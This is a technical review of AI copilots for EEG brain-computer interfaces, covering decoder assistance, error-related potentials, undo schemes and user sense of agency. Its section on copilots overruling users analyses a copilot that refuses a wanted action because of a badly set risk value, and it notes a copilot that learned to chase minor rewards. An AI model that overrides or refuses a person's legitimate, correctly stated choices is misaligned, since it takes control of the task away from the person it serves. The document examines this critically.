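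IDA helped much less with reaching for a target, a task closer to what a robot arm does. In a simulation with a two-jointed arm, McMahan and colleagues tested a noisy user that followed the expert program but repeatedly lapsed into random actions. This user hit 1.6 targets per minute alone and 3.3 with IDA. The expert hit 18.8, so IDA closed only about a tenth of the gap between the noisy user and the expert. Most wrong movements bring the arm closer to some possible target, so the copilot rarely intervenes.

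### The UCLA study

The best-known test of learned assistance with live EEG is *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (September 2025), by Johannes Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). McMahan and colleagues developed IDA in the same laboratory, but this paper tests two other copilots, one that guides a computer cursor and one that helps with a robot arm.

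The participants were three people without motor impairments and one with paralysed legs after a spinal cord injury. The study's dataset record, *Data* (2025), describes the decoder as a convolutional neural network followed by a Kalman filter. The network extracts features of the intended movement from the EEG, and the filter combines them with its previous estimate to produce a smooth velocity. The decoder continues to adapt during use.

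Lee and colleagues took care to stop the decoder from relying on eye movements, which also produce electrical signals at the scalp. In the first stage of training, participants repeated an action for 20 seconds while its name was on the screen. In the second, a name such as "Left Leg" appeared at one of eight positions chosen independently of the action. The correct action moved the cursor towards the name, so a decoder that relied on gaze would do badly. The researchers also tried to recover the name's position from the network's internal activity and couldn't consistently beat the 12.5% accuracy expected from guessing, which is good evidence that the decoder wasn't relying on gaze.

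The participants were a selected group. Four people with spinal cord injuries tried the system, but Lee and colleagues stopped working with two of them after a day because their attempted leg movements didn't produce signals that the decoder could separate well enough. The researchers note that other actions might have worked. The results don't show whether a copilot could have helped these two people. Another person with a spinal cord injury and one healthy person achieved cursor control but left for personal reasons.

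### The cursor copilot

In the cursor task, targets appeared at eight positions about 8 centimetres from the centre of the screen. Participants had 24 seconds to reach each target and had to hold the cursor on it for half a second. According to the press release in Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, the copilot improved performance 3.9-fold for the participant with paralysis and 2.1-fold for the others. The earlier preprint, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, reported an improvement of up to 4.3-fold in the speed of reaching targets.

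The cursor copilot is a neural network with memory, trained by reinforcement learning for 1.2 million steps. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, says the approach uses previous movements and context to infer the user's goal. The goal is much easier to infer with eight fixed positions than it would be on a cluttered screen.

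The test was also lenient about wrong commands. Each trial ended when the cursor held the correct target or time ran out. If a misread command took the cursor to another target, the participant lost time but didn't select anything by mistake. The gains therefore show that the copilot helped people reach targets faster, but not how often it would click the wrong icon.

### An arm that grasps anything within an inch

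In the second task, a robot arm hung above a table with four blocks and four crosses. A vision model located the blocks and crosses in the camera image, and the participant steered the arm horizontally. The arm automatically picked up an available block when it came within 2.54 centimetres (one inch) of the block's centre, and it put blocks down on crosses in the same way.

This spares the user the hardest part of the movement, but it can also make the arm grasp the wrong block after a steering error. The neighbouring blocks were 12 to 14 centimetres apart, and each had a capture zone about 5 centimetres wide, so an arm that drifted straight across the row at a random point would pick up a block about 39% of the time. From the starting position, the directions to neighbouring blocks differed by only 17 to 20 degrees. If the decoded direction was off by that much and the user didn't correct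 it, the arm would pick up the neighbouring block instead.

In four early runs with the participant with paralysis, Lee and colleagues used a stricter rule. A block or cross had to be within range and also have the highest score in a formula based on its distance and the decoded direction of movement. Twice the arm reached a cross but failed to put the block down, causing delays of 18.4 and 10.7 seconds. Once it passed over the correct block and picked up a wrong one. Checking the direction makes the grasp or release depend on the noisy decoder again just when the arm has arrived.

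It might work better to make the arm stay within range for a second or two before grasping, so that a user who noticed the mistake would have some chance to steer away. Every correct grasp would take longer, though, and a decoder with a long delay would need a longer wait.

The system also had two fixed safeguards. Software confined the arm to an area 45 centimetres deep and up to 62 centimetres wide, which prevented a bad command from sending it off the table. The arm also waited five seconds after every pick or place before it could start another, because otherwise it could immediately pick up the block it had just put down, still within range. Neither safeguard depends on the decoder, so both keep working when decoding is poor. They can't stop the arm from grasping the wrong block, though, because all the blocks are inside the permitted area.

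### Ten successes in 32 trials, or 93%

In the simpler version of the arm task, participants had to move one block to one cross. A trial ended when they put a block down anywhere or when the arm had spent 40 seconds moving.

| Participant | Trials per method | Successes without copilot | Successes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| With paralysis | 32 | 0 | 10 (31%) |
| Healthy, first | 32 | 10 (31%) | 25 (78%) |
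| Healthy, second | 16 | 3 (19%) | 8 (50%) |
| Healthy, third | 32 | 12 (38%) | 30 (94%) |

The copilot clearly helped. All ten successes by the participant with paralysis came in assisted trials, which would happen only about once in 2,300 times if the copilot made no difference. But this participant still failed more than two thirds of the assisted trials, which is hard to reconcile with the 93% success rate reported for the study.

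The 93% comes from a longer task, in which participants moved all four blocks to specified crosses. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the participant with paralysis finished it in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and couldn't complete it without the copilot. This participant did seven runs, or 28 blocks, so 93% would fit 26 blocks ending up on the right cross.

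The main difference is that participants could correct mistakes in the longer task. A participant who put a block on the wrong cross could pick it up and try again, and Lee and colleagues scored the blocks' final positions. In the single-block task, the first wrong placement ended the trial.

Retrying probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Six and a half minutes is about 98 seconds per block, enough for two full 40-second attempts and part of a third. If each attempt had a 31% chance of success, at least one of three full attempts would succeed only 68% of the time. Some single-block trials may have failed because time ran out, and the participant may have been better at steering on the days of the longer task. Seven runs are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

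For a device in someone's home, which figure matters more depends on whether mistakes can be undone. A mistake in ordering toy blocks is easy to fix, so the 93% is reasonable there. If one of the objects is a boiling kettle, the 31% is more relevant. Fernández adds that the study had only one patient and that its tasks weren't designed to resemble daily life.

A copilot can also achieve a high success rate while the user controls very little. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) recommends that studies report the assistance policy alongside decoder performance, including when the system acts by itself, asks for confirmation, does nothing or hands back control. For the UCLA arm, this would mean counting how often the automatic grasp closed on a block that the user was only moving the arm past.

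### The simulated user

Few people could supply enough practice to train a copilot from scratch. At ten steps per second, the UCLA cursor copilot's 1.2 million training steps would take a person 33 hours of continuous control. Designers therefore often train a copilot with a simulated user, and the copilot learns to correct that user's mistakes.

Suppose the simulated user wants the glass 80% of the time and the kettle 20%, and the simulated decoder is correct 90% of the time. After the decoder outputs a single "right", the probability that the user wants the kettle is 69%, so the copilot learns to go right. Then a real person with the same preferences uses the copilot with a decoder that is correct 70% of the time. After a single "right", the probability that this person wants the kettle is only 37%, but the copilot still goes right, and it is wrong 63% of the time.

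Too much noise in training causes the opposite problem. A copilot trained with the 70% decoder learns to treat a single "right" as a probable mistake and head for the glass. If the real decoder is 90% accurate, the user did mean "right" in 69% of the cases where the copilot overrules it.

Reddy and colleagues built simulated users by corrupting an expert's actions. A "laggy" user sometimes repeats its last action, and a "noisy" one sometimes makes random errors. Sha and colleagues built theirs from less than five minutes of real operation. At each step, the program finds commands recorded in similar situations, picks one (favoring the closest matches), and replays the short sequence that followed. It also adds occasional smooth disturbances, because the copilot may take the robot to places the person never visited. The recordings can include failed attempts, so the simulated user makes some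 of the same mistakes as the real one.

They compared this with training a neural network to imitate the same short recordings. The table gives average progress through the task in simulation, where 1 is the maximum. The columns show which simulated user was in control during the test.

| Copilot | Peg, expert user | Peg, imitation user | Nut, noisy user | Nut, replay user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
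| None | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Trained with imitation user | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Trained with replay user | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

A poor simulated user can produce a copilot that is worse than none. The copilot trained with the imitation user more than halved an expert's progress in the peg task. It even made the imitation user do worse, so a mismatch between training and testing can't be the only problem. Sha and colleagues think this copilot rarely found successful movements during training and learned to earn smaller rewards instead, such as the one for keeping the gripper upright.

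The copilot trained with the replay user did much better, but its performance still depended on who was in control. In nut threading, it scored 0.81 with the replay user and 0.21 with the imitation user. It also slightly hindered the expert in the peg task. Stronger evidence is that real novices meshed gears more successfully and faster with this copilot than with the other.

All of these simulated users have shaky or delayed movements but broadly head for the right place. The simulated user Farhadi and colleagues built for BRACE has the same limitation. To prepare a copilot for misclassified commands, a simulated user would have to draw its commands from a real confusion matrix, make errors in runs and become less accurate as the day goes on.

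A real user also changes their behaviour in response to the copilot. Sha and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people act the same way with assistance as they did when the data were recorded. Someone who learns that the arm grasps anything within an inch may start taking wide detours around the blocks they don't want, and those paths would not be in the copilot's training data.

*Neural Control and Learning of Simulated Hand Movements* (2026) describes a virtual user that produces artificial muscle signals, observes how a gesture decoder interprets them and changes its movements to get better results. An EEG version would be harder to build because it would need to reproduce how brain signals change when an arm does something unexpected, and recordings from ordinary cued tests contain few such moments.

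## Catching an error after the device has moved

Some wrong commands pass every check and move the device. When the user notices the mistake, such as a robotic arm heading for the wrong object, their brain activity changes within about half a second. A second program, the error detector, can look for this change and trigger a correction, so the user doesn't have to send another command through the decoder that just failed.

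### The brain's response to a mistake

The change is called an error-related potential. It appears when an outcome differs from what a person expected, even if a machine made the mistake and the person only watched. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews a decade of attempts to use it. Researchers isolate it by averaging the EEG after many wrong movements and subtracting the average after correct ones. The difference is strongest over the front and middle of the scalp. It has a positive peak about 200 milliseconds after the movement, a larger negative peak at 250 and a large positive peak at 320.

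A live detector has to judge each movement from a single short recording, so it can't average over several. Most of the studies in the review report accuracies between 70% and 80%, and detectors often recognise correct movements better than errors. But users don't have to learn anything, some detectors still worked months after training, and people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) produced patterns similar to those of healthy people.

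The signal depends on attention. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, found 13 relevant studies, all done in laboratories, with accuracies from 54% to 87.2%. One showed that mental arithmetic weakened the response, and another showed that boredom did. This matters for shared control because a user may stop watching closely when the copilot handles most of the task.

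The user may also be busy imagining the next movement. In *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface*, Bevilacqua, Perdikis and Millán (2020) had ten people imagine movements to steer a speller. Unknown to them, the speller was replaying old recordings with an error rate of about 20%. In later analysis, the detector was 74% accurate when the screen showed continuous feedback and 78% accurate when it didn't. Those figures are hard to interpret because a detector that never raised an alarm would be correct about 80% of the time. More usefully, the detector scored an error higher than a correct command in about 71% of random pairings, so the signal was present but weak.

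### When most alarms are false

Suppose the decoder is correct 80% of the time, and the detector flags 70% of wrong actions (its sensitivity) and passes 70% of correct ones (its specificity). Out of 100 actions, 20 are wrong, and the detector flags 14 of them. It also flags 24 of the 80 correct actions. A system that undoes every flagged action therefore undoes more correct actions than wrong ones.

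The table repeats the calculation for worse decoders. Net progress is calculated on the assumption that a correct action moves the arm one step closer to the goal, a wrong one moves it one step further away, and undoing an action takes no time.

| Decoder accuracy | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are true | Net progress without undo | Net progress with undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 24 | 37% | 60 | 50 |
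| 70% | 21 | 21 | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| 60% | 28 | 18 | 61% | 20 | 30 |
| 40% | 42 | 12 | 78% | −20 | 10 |

Undoing a movement helps only when the decoder is less accurate than the error detector. With the worst decoder, undoing turns a drift away from the goal into slow progress towards it.

A stricter detector can make undoing worthwhile for a good decoder. If it caught only 40% of errors but passed 95% of correct actions, the 80% decoder would get 8 true alarms and 4 false ones per 100 actions, and net progress would rise to 64. As with a confidence gate, the threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If leaving a wrong action in place is four times as bad as cancelling a correct one, undoing is worthwhile whenever more than 20% of alarms are true.

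The user also sees the undo, so there is another chance to catch a mistake. *Human in the collaborative loop* (Pilacinski, Christ and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a robot chose between objects and switched when it detected an error response from an observer. When the robot misread the feedback, the observer produced a second error response, which was easier to classify than the first. If a second detector were 80% accurate, it would restore 19 of the 24 correct actions that the first had cancelled and mistakenly restore 3 of the 14 wrong ones. Net progress would then be about 66. But the researchers found the second response when they later analysed the recordings, so the robot didn't use it live.

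### Stopping, undoing and slowing down

The simplest use of an alarm is to stop the device. *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* suggests this for people supervising factory robots, who could halt a machine without pressing a button. Undoing goes further by reversing the movement. Even-Chen, Stavisky and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility of Automatic Error Detect-and-Undo System in Human Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, argue for automating this because users find it slow and frustrating to correct errors themselves.

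In an early live test that Chavarriaga and colleagues review, two people moved a cursor in steps by imagining movements, and the cursor went back a step whenever a detector signalled an error. Wrong commands fell from about 30% to under 9%. If the detector was equally accurate on right and wrong commands, at 80%, it would also have cancelled 14 of the 70 correct commands in every 100, which the 9% figure does not include. In a similar study with 13 people, accuracy rose less, from about 70% to 80%.

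The evidence on who benefits is mixed. Two studies of spellers found larger gains for people with worse decoders, as predicted in the table. A third, with 16 people, found larger gains for those who spelled better, whose error detectors also gave slightly fewer false alarms. Attention could explain this, because it affects both the brain response used for spelling and the response to errors.

The strongest recent live results come from *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (February 2026). Three men with spinal cord injuries moved a cursor through electrodes in the motor cortex. Their neural activity changed at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor turned away from the target, and the researchers trained a detector to respond to this change. When the detector found an error, the software cut the cursor's speed to 30% of the decoded value, so the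 men could still see where it was going and correct it.

One participant improved on every measure. Another, whose control was poor, reached more targets but didn't steer any straighter. The third already succeeded in nearly all trials and gained little. All three found the task easier with damping. The detector also helped in tasks it had not been trained on, such as holding a virtual cup steady under an ice dispenser.

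A false alarm sets the user back less if the device slows down than if it undoes the movement, because a correct movement still covers 30% of its distance. However, the detector needs recalibrating every day, and it reads the same electrodes as the decoder, so a failing electrode could affect both.

For walking, combining error detection with command decoding is still at an early stage. Soriano-Segura, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of error-related potentials during the command of a lower-limb exoskeleton*, report that a neural network detected errors accurately, but they have not yet combined it with a command decoder or tested it on patients with spinal cord injuries.

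### Lowering the belief in a goal

The copilot can also treat an alarm as evidence about what the user wants. If the arm has just moved towards the kettle, the 70% detector is 70% likely to raise an alarm if the user wants the glass and 30% likely if they want the kettle. In Bayesian updating, that alarm counts as much as one more "left" from a 70% decoder. After a "right" from the 80% decoder, the odds favour the kettle by 4 to 1, and one alarm cuts them to 1.7 to 1. The copilot should keep moving towards the kettle, but a second alarm would make the glass more likely.

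Wang, Chen and Lin, in *Error-Related Potential-Based Shared Autonomy via Deep Recurrent Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent whose only human input is the user's error-related potential. The agent searches an 11 × 11 grid for a target that the user can see but the agent can detect only from the same square or a neighbouring one. After each move, it receives a 1 if the detector found an error and a 0 if not. A neural network with memory, trained on simulated users, combines these signals over time.

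| Simulated detector | Average steps, open grid | Average steps, with obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 50.7 |
| 70% accurate | 34.8 | 40.8 |
| 80% accurate | 24.0 | 25.7 |

Below 70% accuracy, the signal made little difference because the agent could search systematically without it. The detector's accuracy during training also mattered. When the real accuracy was 70%, an agent trained with a perfect detector needed about 40 steps, compared with about 27 for one trained at 75%. The agent learned to turn at every alarm when trained with a perfect detector, but to wait for more evidence when trained with an unreliable one.

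Wang and colleagues then recruited 16 people, but excluded seven whose detectors were below 70% accurate and lost two more to battery problems. The remaining seven watched 19 searches on each grid. The searches succeeded within 60 steps 81% of the time on the open grid and 85% on the grid with obstacles, compared with 80% and 69% for the unaided agent in simulation. The difference is negligible on the open grid but looks real on the grid with obstacles. However, the simulated figure is an average over thousands of random searches, and the 19 that people watched may have been easier.

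The abstract reports that real users made the agent 14.9% faster, but the body of the paper gives 12.4% and 8.4%. Those averages also exclude failed searches. At about three seconds per move, a typical successful search took more than a minute. In the grid with obstacles, four of the seven detectors fell below the 70% minimum that Wang and colleagues had set.

### Starting without calibration

Error detectors normally need calibration, in which the researchers know which movements are wrong. *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials* (Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to skip this step. A cursor moved around a 5 × 5 grid while the user silently judged each move. For each possible target, the program worked out which past moves would have been mistakes if that target were the real one. It then checked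 how well those labels separated the brain signals into two distinct groups. Labels based on the real target should separate the signals more cleanly than labels based on a wrong one.

Opposite corners are hard to tell apart because most moves towards one are moves away from the other, so swapping the two labels can fit the signals equally well. The program distinguished them using a special "goal reached" action and the fact that error responses are stronger on average.

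Eight people each watched 500 actions over about 50 minutes. The first target took 165 steps on average, or roughly 16 minutes including rest breaks. Later targets took about 60 steps each, although no square was more than eight moves away. The cursor reached an average of 6.88 correct targets and 1.50 wrong ones per person, so about 18% of the targets it reached were wrong. The number of correct targets ranged from two to 16 across participants.

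Iturrate and colleagues also simulated ordinary calibration using the same recordings. Calibration took about 200 actions, leaving time for only 4.0 correct targets, but the system made just 0.1 wrong choices. Skipping calibration therefore lets a user start sooner but leads to more wrong goals. That might be acceptable for a cursor but not for a robotic arm near a kettle. Users also had to keep the same target in mind while the cursor was searching, because switching could greatly slow the search and attach wrong labels to the signals that the program learned from.

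### Teaching the copilot for next time

A copilot can also use the signal to change its future behaviour. Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021), in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, used it to learn how much room people prefer a robot arm to leave around obstacles. In the first experiment, eight able-bodied people watched the arm move past a wine glass. They pushed a joystick to start the arm and let go if they expected a collision, which made the arm swerve away. The joystick therefore triggered the immediate correction, and the copilot used the brain signal only for learning.

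The method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what someone values from examples of behaviour:

1. The detector estimates the probability that the user saw an error during a movement.
2. The movement gets a weight of 1 minus that probability, so paths that seemed fine count more.
3. The program fits a reward function that gives high values to distances from the glass typical of the heavily weighted paths.
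4. It finds a path with a high reward and adjusts the arm's settings to produce similar ones.

Averaging weighted paths is much less affected by a poor detector than undoing is. In a simplified example, three paths pass 4, 10 and 12 centimetres from the glass and have weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, so their weighted average is 10.3 centimetres. If the detector misses the user's alarm at the first path and gives it a weight of 0.8, the average falls only to 8.8 centimetres.

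The detector was 83% accurate when the researchers specified when it should check for an error, but only 70% accurate when it monitored the movement continuously. It responded an average of 0.76 seconds after the joystick release. Batzianoulis and colleagues say that using its output to control the arm directly would have made the paths unreliable.

Users corrected 60 of 224 movements before learning and 9 of 336 afterwards. In a second experiment, five other people had the arm pick up objects and place them among obstacles, and corrections fell from 41 of 192 to 24 of 320. Three example movements worked as well as five, although calibrating the detector had already taken about 400.

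Some of this improvement would probably have come from any sensible settings, because the earlier paths used random ones. People with less accurate detectors had to make more corrections, which is some evidence that the brain signal mattered. The signal also looked much the same in a control test where participants only watched while someone else held the joystick. That is encouraging for people who can't use a joystick, but they would still need another way to make the arm swerve.

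Newer work tries to train whole policies this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) and *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) both use recordings of 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes to simulate the feedback. The second trains an arm for 250,000 steps to carry objects past obstacles. A person judging one step every three seconds would need over 200 hours to give that much feedback live.

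Error signals can retrain the command decoder too, but false alarms make this risky. With the 80% decoder from the earlier example, treating every flagged command as wrong would produce 24 bad labels and 14 good ones. Learning only from the 62 commands that raised no alarm is safer, because 56 of them (90%) are correct. One study in Chavarriaga and colleagues' review retrained its decoder on unflagged trials.

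### A separate way to stop

A deliberate stop signal can be much more reliable than an error-related potential. In a feasibility and safety study, Crea, Nann and colleagues (2018) had seven healthy people drink from a cup while wearing a motorised exoskeleton on one arm. They looked to the right to start reaching for the cup or putting it back, and imagined hand movements to grasp or release it. Looking to the left reset the system at any time. An electrode beside the eye detected the glances by electrooculography (EOG).

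In calibration tests, the eye signal had a hit rate of 94.3% and a false alarm rate of 5.7%, compared with 64.7% and 17.0% for imagined movement. If a leftward glance worked as well as these figures suggest, the 80% decoder would get about 19 true stops and 5 false ones per 100 commands, rather than 14 and 24. But Crea and colleagues didn't test how reliably the reset worked, and someone who glances left at a visitor could trigger it by accident. Some people with severe paralysis also lose control of their eyes.

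Users can instead send "undo" through the main decoder, but Bevilacqua and colleagues point out that this command is as error-prone as the others. It also needs its own imagined movement, which means either giving up one used for steering or adding another class that the decoder can confuse with the rest.

Explicit confirmation prevents the mistake instead of repairing it. Suppose the 80% decoder selects an object and then reads a "yes" or "no" with the same accuracy. If the errors are independent, 64% of attempts go ahead correctly, 4% go ahead wrongly and 32% have to start again. About 6% of executed actions are then wrong, down from 20%. But if a slipped cap biases the decoder toward one output, it may select the wrong object and then confirm it.

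Confirmation can be slow. In *EEG-Driven AR-Robot System for Zero-Touch Grasping Manipulation*, the time from selection to confirmation averaged 15.2 seconds of the 39.9-second cycle. The robot succeeded in 97.2% of grasps, and the only failure came from an EEG misclassification. The three participants felt in control but reported noticeable fatigue afterwards.

| Method | Typical delay | What the user has to do | Faults shared with an EEG decoder |
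|---|---|---|---|
| Error-related potential | 0.3–0.8 s after noticing the error | Watch closely | Loose electrodes, noise and lapses of attention |
| Eye movement | About 1.5 s | Glance to one side | Few, apart from shared recording equipment |
| "Undo" by imagined movement | About 3 s or more | Imagine another movement | All of them |
| Confirmation before acting | Up to 15 s | Answer before every action | Depends on the signal used to answer |

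An error-related potential takes the least effort from the user and can be the fastest signal, so it suits frequent small mistakes. An eye movement is better for an emergency stop, if the user can make one reliably. A wheelchair can use both by slowing down after an error-related potential and stopping fully after an eye movement.

### Actions that can't be undone

Undo works for a cursor, and usually for a robotic arm moving through empty space. It can't reverse a spill of boiling water, a broken glass or a collision. An arm moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 15 centimetres in the 0.76 seconds that Batzianoulis and colleagues' detector took. A glass dropped from a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor in 0.4 seconds, before most detectors have finished recording the user's response. Reversing can also be dangerous, for example when someone has stepped behind a wheelchair, so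 a risk filter needs to check the undo movement too.

For these actions, the device needs the user's reaction before it moves. Pilacinski and colleagues describe a system in which the robot first showed its intended action and the user's brain response served as a veto. The system classified these responses with 77.57% accuracy, which isn't enough on its own for pouring boiling water. The copilot could still use the veto for the reversible part of the task, moving the kettle over the cup, and then require explicit confirmation before tilting it.

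## When the copilot overrules a command the user meant

Any copilot that can replace an incorrect command can also replace a correct one. Suppose the user wants the tea on the right and the decoder correctly outputs "right", but the copilot predicts that the user wants the water on the left and moves the arm left. The user sees the arm go the wrong way and can't tell whether the decoder or the copilot caused it.

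The argument for accepting some of these mistakes is that a decoded command is only weak evidence of what the user wants, and that the copilot often predicts the result of a movement better than the user can. On this view, the copilot should take the action with the highest expected value for the user, whether or not it matches the command.

### Why a perfectly obedient copilot does worse

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove a version of this argument. In their model, a person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot has to infer what they want from the orders. Before each action, the robot calculates the expected value of every option, given all the orders so far, and chooses the best. The ordered action is one of those options, so the robot can't do worse on average than if it had obeyed, and it can do better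 only by disobeying. The best robot obeys every time only if the person never makes a mistake.

When orders are less reliable, the robot has more to gain from disobeying in the long run, but it also takes longer to learn what the person wants.

The model assumes that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. With the settings in the paper's simulations, a person is about 20 times as likely to give an order worth 10 as one worth 4. But a decoder confuses "left" with "right" just as often when one of them leads to a boiling kettle, so a copilot should take its error rates from the decoder's confusion matrix instead. The proof still holds with this change because it needs only a correct model of the errors.

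A copilot also needs a correct model of what people might want, which is much harder to get. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about disobeys too often, and can do worse than a robot that simply obeys. A robot whose model includes irrelevant factors is more obedient, and still does better than one that simply obeys. They recommend erring on the side of obedience while the models are imperfect.

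### Three commands that look like mistakes

A wheelchair user drives towards a light chair to push it out of the way. The copilot correctly predicts a collision, but the user wants one. Suppose the copilot gives "push the chair" a prior probability of 1%, and the decoder chooses between "forward" and "turn" with 70% accuracy. The decoder must then output "forward" six more times than "turn" before pushing becomes the more probable goal, which takes 15 commands on average. If the designer never listed pushing as a goal, the copilot can't infer it from any number of commands.

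In another case, the user wants a pill bottle that the kettle hides from the camera. The copilot interprets each "right" as a request for the kettle or as an error. Under the first premise, one command is weak evidence, but the copilot has no evidence that the bottle exists except the commands. Phang and Hirata's hidden targets posed the same problem. McMahan and colleagues' rule of intervening only when doing so suits every goal on the list doesn't solve it, because the bottle isn't on that list.

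Suppose a user wants a robotic arm to bring tea while it is hot, and there is a 2% chance of a spill. If the user values the tea at 10 and a spill at −100, the expected value is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100, or 7.8, so the arm should go ahead. But if the designer set the value of a spill at −1,000, the copilot calculates −10.2 and refuses. Better sensors wouldn't prevent this refusal, because the decoder read the command correctly and the copilot predicted the risk correctly.

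The argument therefore depends on an unstated assumption that the copilot knows how much each outcome is worth to the user. That assumption is fairly safe when a command would drive the user into a wall, but unsafe when it involves hot tea. A user can reasonably accept a risk to their own lap, but not on behalf of a visitor sitting next to them, so the copilot has a better reason to intervene when the visitor is in range.

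The first premise also weakens as evidence comes in. If the user confirms through a reliable signal that they want the tea now, the decoder's noise no longer justifies an override.

### What users gain and lose from automation

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of dividing the work. Thirty healthy people, each with a mobile robot, worked in pairs in a simulated kitchen. Each pair had ten minutes to serve both members the right meal and drink.

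In assisted teleoperation, users steered the robot with their eyes, looked at an object to select it, and chose between two actions by imagining movement. Shared autonomy was the same, except that users looked at a destination and the robot drove itself there. In full automation, users chose a meal and a drink by imagining movement, and the robots did everything else. In all three modes, users could cancel a pending EEG choice by clenching their jaw.

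| | Assisted teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 2 of 15 (13.3%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 10 of 15 (66.7%) |
| Trials that ran out of time | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Average completion time | 483 s | 425 s | 151 s |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 s | 143 s | 17 s |

Both kinds of automation clearly beat teleoperation. The gap between 80% and 66.7% is only two trials and could easily be due to chance. It is also weak evidence about the effect of autonomy, because users picked objects with an eye tracker in shared autonomy and with a 59% accurate EEG decoder in full automation. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that a different design might have changed the result.

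No trial ran out of time in full automation, so all five failures must have involved wrong items. Each trial required four EEG choices, and a 59% accurate decoder would get all four right only 12% of the time. The system improved on this by waiting for three matching outputs in a row. The jaw clench, which it detected with 96% accuracy, probably corrected many of the remaining errors.

In the news report *Brain-controlled assistive robots work best when they share the workload with users*, Setionago (2026) writes that shared autonomy preserved a stronger sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens. In the paper the report covers, users scored higher on feeling in control with shared autonomy than with full automation, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). They generally preferred full automation, which also had the lowest workload.

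People who depend on these devices may have other preferences. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, describe an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks. Full autonomy took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control.

The robots in the kitchen study ignored only commands that were impossible to carry out, so the study doesn't show how people react to being overruled. Experiments on the sense of agency address that question more directly.

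### Feeling in control without being in control

Collier and colleagues had 24 people steer a robot arm to objects with a joystick. The software blended their commands with its own in proportions they weren't told. As the robot's share rose, participants felt less in control, and the arm's path became shorter. The robot always had the correct target, so even correct help weakened the feeling of control. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* reports that, with a computer mouse, slight assistance left the sense of agency intact and only stronger assistance reduced it.

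Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, found that people can feel more in control when a computer ignores some of their commands. Seventeen students steered a moving dot into a square with two keys. In half the trials, the computer ignored key presses that would have turned the dot away from the square, about 42% of all presses. Only one student noticed. When the dot responded 400 or 700 milliseconds after a key press, the students felt more in control in the trials where the computer ignored some presses. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, ignoring presses made no difference to how in control they felt.

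The delay probably explains much of the disagreement. People can tell what each command did when a device responds at once, but when it responds late, they judge their control by whether things are going well. EEG users likely do the latter, since the Cybathlon decoder's delay was about 1.6 seconds.

*Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015) supports this with a live EEG experiment in which 15 healthy people moved a cursor by imagining hand movements. In the first of two studies, participants felt in control in 84% of trials when the cursor followed the decoder without added delay. When the software reversed the cursor's direction, the figure fell to between 20% and 34%, and adding a delay made no significant difference. Participants felt more in control the more often the cursor moved in the intended direction, and the decoder's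 accuracy explained less than 0.1% of the remaining variation. Even when the cursor moved at random, they felt in control in 39% of trials.

Users will often feel more in control when a copilot silently corrects a misread command, but they will feel less in control if it overrules a correctly decoded one, and they may blame their own concentration.

Timing also matters. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* reports that help with a slipping object reduced users' sense of agency, but reduced it less when the help came 400 to 500 milliseconds after the slip, about when users would have reacted themselves. A few users seem to have mistaken the robot's movement for their own.

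### Leaving the user the decisions that matter

A copilot can avoid many overrides by asking for fewer commands. Handelman, Osborn and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Shared Control of Bimanual Robotic Limbs With a Brain-Machine Interface for Self-Feeding* with a man who had lived with a spinal cord injury for about 30 years and had electrodes implanted in both sides of his brain. Two robot arms held a knife and fork. Positioning them involves 12 directions of movement and rotation, but he controlled at most four at a time and the robot handled the rest.

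The robot brought the fork to the food, and the user moved it over the piece he wanted. The robot then brought the knife, and he chose where to cut. He moved the knife down while pulling the fork away. The robot carried the piece to his face, and he guided it into his mouth. He decided what to eat and how much, and didn't have to use commands to set wrist angles.

His decoder was 64% accurate for the left hand and 68% for the right, where chance was 20%. In 37 trials, he cut a piece and brought it to his face seven times, and in another seven the food fell off the fork. One piece was also too big for a single bite. Most of the trials were for adjusting the system, so seven in 37 isn't a fair estimate of how well it would work once tuned.

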